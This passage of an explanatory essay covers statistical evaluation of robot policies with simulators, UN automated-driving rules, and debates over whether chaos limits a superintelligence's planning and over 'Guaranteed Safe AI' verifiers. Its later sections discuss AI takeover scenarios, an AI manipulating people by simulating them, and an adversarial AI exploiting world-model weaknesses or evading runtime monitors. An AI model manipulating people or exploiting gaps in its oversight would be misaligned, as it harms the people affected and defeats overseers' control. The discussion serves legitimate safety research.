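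The correction also applies only to the policy whose trials produced it. A simulator that overestimates one policy's performance by 10 points may underestimate the next policy's, so each new policy needs its own paired trials.

### When simulated twins add only noise

Suppose the simulator has exactly the right success rate, 60 per cent, but its individual outcomes are unrelated to the real ones, so twins agree only by chance. The variance of $Y_i - f_i$ is then $0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48$, twice that of the real outcomes alone, and the standard error of the combined estimate rises to 0.099. The engineer would get a more precise estimate from the real trials alone, even though the simulator's success rate is correct.

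This can be avoided by giving the simulator less weight. With a weight $w$, the estimate becomes

$$\hat\mu_w = \bar Y + w\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the real success rate, $\bar f_n$ is the twins' success rate, and $\bar f_N$ is the rate in the further simulations. A weight of 1 gives the earlier formula, and a weight of 0 leaves only the real trials. The weight with the smallest error is

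$$w = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(Y,f)}{\operatorname{var}(f)\,(1+n/N)}.$$

If the outcomes are unrelated, their covariance is zero and so is the best weight. In the example with 20 per cent disagreement, the best weight is about 0.59, which gives an estimate of 61.2 per cent with a standard error of 0.057 instead of 0.063. In practice, the engineer must estimate the weight from the same few paired trials, so the real gain is slightly smaller. PPI++, a 2023 refinement of prediction-powered inference, sets the weight this way, whereas SureSim always uses a weight of 1.

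Badithela and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested the second policy from only the three easiest starting positions. The average scores were close, at 0.983 in reality and 0.932 in simulation, but the correlation between twins was about −0.05. The few real failures seemed to depend on details that the simulation did not reproduce. The differences between twins had a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.014 for the real scores, and adding simulations did not help.

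Even a perfect simulator can have this problem if the task is noisy. Suppose the robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time in half of all situations and 30 per cent of the time in the other half, and the simulator reproduces both probabilities exactly. A simulated run still disagrees with its paired real trial 30 per cent of the time, because chance affects each outcome separately. With 50 paired trials and a weight of 1, the standard error is about 0.079, larger than the 0.069 from real trials alone.

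The solution is to run each simulated twin many times and average the results. This removes most of the simulator's random variation, so each twin's score is close to 0.9 or 0.3 and the standard error falls to about 0.056. Badithela and colleagues similarly averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real starting position.

Averaging simulator runs doesn't remove the luck in the real trials, however. It helps only to the extent that some situations are harder than others and the simulator can predict which. If the robot had a 60 per cent chance of success in every situation, even a perfect simulator with unlimited runs would save no real trials under this method. The same applies to a chaotic task whose outcome depends on details too small to measure. Even if the simulator's success rate were right, engineers would need as many real trials to confirm it as they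 would without the simulator.

### Harms too rare to appear in the trials

Paired trials provide little information about events that almost never happen. Suppose a policy causes harm with probability $p$ in each trial. The chance of seeing no harm in $N$ independent trials is $(1-p)^N$. To find the largest $p$ that is still compatible with a harmless record at 95 per cent confidence, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

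$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a robot causes no harm in n trials, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its harm rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Sixty trials without harm therefore rule out only harm rates above about 5 per cent. To show that a robot breaks something in fewer than one push in a million, an engineer would need three million pushes without any breakage, which would take a single robot almost three years at one push every 30 seconds. If one push did break something, the engineer would need about 4.7 million pushes in total for the same confidence.

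American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with the same confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, its developer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take nearly 14 years to drive that far.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future use. Three million pushes on one shelf don't represent use in a warehouse with many kinds of shelf. If the developer changes the policy halfway through, the earlier trials are, strictly speaking, evidence about a different policy.

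A simulator can run millions of trials overnight, but applying the rule of three to them bounds only the simulator's harm rate. The correction from paired trials does not help either. If harm occurs once in 10,000 pushes, 60 real trials have a 99.4 per cent chance of containing none. If their simulated twins contain none either, the correction is zero and the formula returns the simulator's harm rate, which could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without any sign of it in the paired trials.

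Engineers can make better use of simulated trials by concentrating on dangerous situations, such as another car cutting in, and then weighting the results by how often those situations occur in reality. Badithela and colleagues point out that the results can still be biased, because the real mix of situations is hard to model. Near misses are more common than crashes, so a moderate number of real trials can show whether the simulator produces them at the right rate. This is only a partial check, because the simulator could still be wrong about how many near misses become crashes.

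### The UN rules on automated driving

Regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer presents simulations as evidence that a self-driving car is safe. In June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. UNECE also drew up a matching global technical regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after release.

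The manufacturer combines this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Simulations can support the argument only if the manufacturer shows that they are credible. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, this duty covers track and road tests as well as the whole simulation *toolchain*, meaning the simulator and the software and models that work with it. The law firm Sidley adds that the manufacturer must understand the toolchain's limitations, and that authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

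These accounts describe the draft. S&P Global (2026) reports that the framework UNECE adopted in June also requires credible testing methods, including simulation.

Two standard techniques would help a manufacturer show that its simulator is credible. A *sensitivity analysis* varies each input to find which ones affect the result most. For example, a car braking from 20 metres per second stops in about 29 metres if the friction coefficient between tyres and road is 0.7, but in about 34 metres if it is 0.6. A simulator that slightly overestimates friction could therefore predict a near miss where a real car would crash. An *uncertainty analysis* combines the likely errors in all the inputs, and in the model itself, into a range for the result. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries mention a credibility framework for simulation but do not specify whether either analysis is compulsory. Without these analyses,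 a manufacturer could show that its simulator matched a set of track tests but would have little basis for claiming that it is accurate in other conditions.

UNECE is also preparing a guidance document. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes it as a table that sets explanations and examples beside the text of the rules. The guidance covers simulation credibility but, according to GlobalAutoRegs, introduces no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs also describes a European Commission proposal for the guidance that would let assessors
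run confirmatory tests, which check the manufacturer's claims, in simulation too, as long as the tests stay within what the toolchain can handle. If assessors used the manufacturer's own toolchain, such a test could repeat the errors it was meant to find.

UNECE's earlier regulation on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, has an annex on assessing the credibility of simulation toolchains. Under that regulation, a human driver remains responsible for the car at all times and can correct some of the errors that the simulations missed, but an automated system has no driver to do this.

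According to the session report that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass or fail criteria. Manufacturers can therefore choose tests that suit their vehicles, but they and the authorities presumably have to judge how accurate a simulator must be.

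Monitoring after release can provide evidence about rare harms that no practical amount of testing beforehand could. If 10,000 cars each drive 30,000 miles in a year, they cover 300 million miles in total, the distance that the rule of three requires for fatal crashes. Manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. To calculate a rate from the reports, an authority would also need to know how far the cars had driven and when their software had changed.

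The recorded data could also provide new paired trials. An engineer could start the simulator from the situation recorded a few seconds before a crash and check whether it predicts the crash. This could expose an error that affects the whole fleet. The engineer would also need a random sample of uneventful drives, because a simulator that predicted crashes everywhere would reproduce every reported crash.

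## Does chaos limit what an advanced AI could foresee?

A much more capable AI system might have better sensors, computers and models, which would improve many of the forecasts described so far. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even a superintelligence could not foresee every result of its actions in detail. People who discuss such systems sometimes assume otherwise. Heninger and Johnson define a superintelligence as something with unlimited cognitive ability and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics.

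### Skill ceilings and long plans

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and claimed that nothing in the future would be uncertain to it. Heninger and Johnson reply that such an intelligence would need perfect measurements, which quantum mechanics appears to rule out. In a chaotic system, even an almost perfect measurement gives an accurate forecast only for a limited time. They conclude that some tasks have a low *ceiling*, a limit on performance that no amount of intelligence can exceed.

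AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the same two authors, illustrates this with three games. People already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly. Chess left plenty of room to improve on human play, and computers have been better than the best human since 1997. In pinball, errors grow at least fivefold with each bounce by Heninger's calculation, so nobody can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before returning to the flippers.

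AI Impacts applies the idea to a story about an AI confined to a computer. The AI makes a remark to its operator, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, starting a chain of events that ends with factories building weapons to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such plans ridiculous because some link in the chain would depend on a chaotic process. It adds that it knows the story only by word of mouth, and that few people's worries about AI depend on it.

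Ordinary uncertainty is enough to make most plans with many steps fail. If a plan needs 20 steps to succeed in turn, each with a 90 per cent chance, the whole plan works about 12 per cent of the time. A more intelligent planner might raise each chance to 99.9 per cent, and the plan would then work about 98 per cent of the time. Chaos can prevent this improvement. When a step depends on the exact state of a chaotic system well beyond its prediction horizon, more thought won't help and better measurement will help very little.

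### Weather, markets and brains

Weather is the strongest case for a limit on prediction, and few scientists doubt that the atmosphere is chaotic. AI Impacts puts the limit at about 10 days, after which simulations do worse than historical averages. That figure reflects the forecasting systems of the time, and the physical limit is usually given as two weeks. A superintelligence with much better instruments might therefore gain several days, but it probably could not predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon three months ahead.

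Other natural events are hard to forecast for different reasons. The slow churning of the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but AI Impacts thinks errors there would take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably, so this chaos doesn't limit forecasts for the next century. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because conditions inside a fault are hard to measure, so better instruments might help a great deal.

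The evidence for chaos in markets is weak. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) mentions studies that report it but questions their findings, because so many things affect prices that chaos is hard to tell from noise. It instead describes markets as *anti-inductive*, meaning that when traders discover a pattern, they trade on it until it disappears. This is a different obstacle from chaos, and it doesn't affect all traders equally. A trader who could find patterns that nobody else can might profit from them for a long time.

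There is also little evidence about chaos in societies. Traffic flow can vary chaotically, although engineers try to design roads that prevent this. Historians still debate whether one person can have a lasting effect on history.

Individual neurons can behave chaotically in the laboratory. Experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid produced steady, periodic and chaotic activity, though some of the stimulation was far from natural. The retina is a clearer example. When a light flashes fewer than 9 times a second, the retina responds to each flash in the same way. Above 9 flashes a second, its response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic.

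Researchers disagree about whether the brain as a whole is chaotic. Scalp electrodes record irregular activity that could be either chaos or noise. The clearest chaos appears during epileptic seizures, when small differences double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The measured Lyapunov exponent, an indicator of chaos, starts to fall some minutes before a seizure, so it can help predict one. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis suggesting that chaos could help the brain calculate probabilities, but the analysis doesn't show that real brains use chaos this way.

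AI Impacts infers that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within a second. The doubling times don't support a limit that short. If differences between the copy and the original double every 0.4 seconds and start at a millionth of the size that matters, the copy stays accurate for about 8 seconds. Behaviour can also be predictable when individual neurons are not. Young and Pugeault's simulated walkers moved chaotically but mostly stayed upright. Similarly, we may be able to predict that someone will be at work tomorrow morning without being able to predict the activity of a single neuron. AI Impacts accepts that much human behaviour is predictable, and claims only that some important aspects of it probably are not.

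AI Impacts suggests that chaos in people's behaviour would make them harder to manipulate. An AI could not test messages on a simulation of a particular person and know exactly how the real person would respond. But it could run the simulation many times, as weather forecasters do with an ensemble, and choose the message that worked most often. It could also talk to the person and adjust to the replies, as a human con artist does. These methods would fail if the statistics of a person's behaviour also changed chaotically, which AI Impacts raises as a possibility but does not claim to have shown. AI Impacts proposed studying how successful the most skilled human brainwashers are, but had not done so.

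### Avoiding, correcting and removing chaos

Skilled pinball players catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. Heninger describes this technique and says that professionals score mostly in the parts of the board where the motion is predictable. He still concludes that there is a limit to how well anyone can play pinball, because a player who can't predict the ball can't plan to do consistently well.

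Critics reply that the players' success refutes this conclusion, and they seem to be right on this point. The calculation limits how far ahead an observer can predict the path of a ball bouncing freely between three disks, but it doesn't limit the score, because a good player rarely lets the ball bounce there for long. More generally, a plan requires forecasts only of the things it depends on. For example, an agent that can take a guaranteed reward instead of a chaotic gamble doesn't need to predict how the gamble would turn out.

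An agent that can't avoid a chaotic process may still be able to correct the process as it unfolds, which requires only short forecasts. Fusion reactors, for example, use magnets to hold a turbulent plasma in place without anyone predicting the path of each eddy. AI Impacts agrees that people can partly control some chaotic systems, including the weather, if they keep adjusting their actions.

AI Impacts also argues that a brain would be uncontrollable if it amplified the random motion of atoms into visible behaviour, because corrections would have to be atom-sized and made inside the brain. This seems too strong. A controller can wait until a disturbance is large enough to measure, wherever it began, and then apply a larger correction. Controlling a brain is difficult because the controller must measure the right quantities and act on them quickly enough. Nobody could control every detail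 of a brain this way through conversation alone, but changing a person's mind about one decision would require far less.

A third option is to change the surroundings. A pinball player could put a magnet under the table, or open the machine and alter the score. A government can reduce hurricane damage without forecasting where a storm will go, by changing insurance rules so that fewer people build on the coast. AI Impacts suggests that any intelligent planner has a reason to reduce chaos, since plans work better in a predictable world. It cites the political scientist James C. Scott, who observed that planned forests, farms and cities tend to be simpler than those that grow without a plan. An advanced AI that simplified the world in this way might remove things that people value, so chaos could make the AI more disruptive instead of less capable.

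Chaos limits human planners too, yet people have travelled to the Moon and live in Antarctica. It would prevent an AI from greatly outperforming people only if they had already found most of the useful regularities in the world, which nobody has shown. An AI in conflict with people would only need to plan better than they do, not as well as chaos allows.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. They cite, among other evidence, Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence probably brings smaller benefits where there is chaos, but suggests another explanation for the data, that leaders may also need skills such as charisma. It also thinks people with narrow AI tools are unlikely to be able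 to compete effectively with a superintelligence.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than about how much they matter. Chaos is a serious obstacle to a plan that has to run by itself after a single action, as in the story of the changed tone of voice, because nobody is there to correct it. It is a much smaller obstacle to an AI that can keep observing and intervening. But such an AI needs sensors, some means of acting, and repeated contact with the system it is trying to control, and its overseers might be able to detect or cut off any of these.

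### Checking an action before allowing it

Overseers may also have to decide whether to allow a particular action, although they may be worse at predicting its results than the AI that proposed it. Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a separate system should check the AI's output and produce evidence that people can audit. The proposal has three parts:

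- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. It need not be a neural network, unlike the learned simulators that also go by this name.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the action meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

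They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also become outdated, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them. They compare the present situation with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of the bridges built collapsed within a decade. Better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

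The world model doesn't have to be exact. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* asks for a *conservative overapproximation* where possible, meaning a model that allows for every relevant outcome that could really happen, and perhaps for some that could not. Suppose an AI proposes a push that leaves the box sliding along the shelf at $v = 0.5$ metres per second. With friction coefficient $\mu$ and gravity $g$, the box slides a distance of

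$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}.$$

If the world model gives only a range of 0.2 to 0.4 for $\mu$, the box will slide between 3.2 and 6.4 cm. With a camera error of up to 2 mm, the verifier has to allow for 6.6 cm. It can approve the push if the box's centre of mass is 10 cm from the edge, without a more precise value for friction. If the distance is only 5 cm, it has to reject the push, even though the box would stop safely if $\mu$ were 0.4. If friction falls outside the stated range in at most one push in 10,000 and nothing else in the model is wrong, the verifier can guarantee that an approved push has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending the box over the edge.

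### Whether the world model can be good enough

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that the real world rarely fits a complete set of rules. Physics, chemistry and biology have no such set, and even if they did, software could hardly get accurate enough data about its situation. Any proof would therefore apply to a simplified model of the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers could guarantee that its software would run as designed but not that it would land successfully.

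The post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that a guarantee applies to a model, but argues that the model can be true without being precise. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. In a separate reply to Dickson, Agustín Martinez Suñe points out that the proposal does not promise a zero failure rate, since the specification can refer to probabilities of harm.

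The post also describes safeguards for when the model is wrong. A *runtime monitor* checks whether what happens is within the range the model allows, and switches the AI to a more cautious policy if it isn't. In the box example, a slide of 8 cm would show that the assumed range of friction, or something else in the model, was wrong. The verifier can also limit its guarantee to a short period, after which the AI needs a new one. In one design, an advanced controller may act freely as long as the verifier can show that a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety.

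Zac Hatfield-Dodds raises a different objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks the proposal only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. This is true, and showing it can take many measurements. By the rule of three, an engineer would need about 30,000 measured pushes without an exception to confirm with 95 per cent confidence that friction leaves its range in fewer than one push in 10,000. But moving the problem may still be useful, because the friction measurements remain valid for any AI that proposes similar pushes, whereas a record of safe trials applies only to the policy that produced it.

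However, an AI may not propose similar pushes. Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, warns that a powerful AI adversary would look for and exploit weaknesses in the model. Policies already exploit flaws in simulators when doing so earns a higher reward. The accuracy required of the world model therefore depends on the AI's capabilities, and a range of friction that is adequate for an ordinary robot may be inadequate for an AI that searches for the one greasy patch on the shelf.

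Human behaviour is harder still to model. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could write a conservative model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. The critic also asks what share of valuable work AI systems could do if they were restricted to tasks that a verifier can handle. Defenders of the approach can point to uses in aviation, railways and self-driving cars, but these don't show that it would work for an AI that advises a government or negotiates a contract.

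Another comment under the same post calls it "risible" to think such models could be both correct and informative. The commenter likes runtime monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if anyone believed the guarantee. That objection is unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't.

Most of these objections concern ordinary ignorance and would apply in a world without chaos. Chaos can also make conservative bounds widen exponentially. If errors grow fivefold per step, an uncertainty of 0.1 mm becomes 31 cm after five steps. The verifier's statement that the box will be within 31 cm of its target is then correct but useless. This supports the defenders' preference for short periods.

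The problem may disappear if the verifier checks a policy that uses feedback instead of a fixed list of commands. Feedback can hold the same error within a millimetre for any number of steps, even if the model's growth factor is slightly wrong. Chaos therefore restricts which actions can have a guarantee, but doesn't make guarantees impossible. A verifier could much more easily approve a robot that keeps correcting a box's position, or a plan with a wide margin for error, than a single push meant to set off a long sequence of collisions.

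Computational difficulty can also limit verification, even without chaos or missing data. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Robin Young reports ongoing work to prove that verifying the meaning of a system's own output is NP-complete for the system, even in simplified forms of the task. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a practical amount of time, though many cases may be easy.

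Guaranteed safe AI is still mostly a research programme. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a priority but describes them as still challenging to build. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, ARIA, a British government research agency, is the main funder of one leading version, and its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million. According to the same site, current techniques cannot verify meaningful properties of the AI systems that companies deploy. Defenders of the approach claim only that it deserves serious investment, and they expect AI tools to make world models much quicker to build. Critics doubt that this help will arrive before the systems that most need checking.
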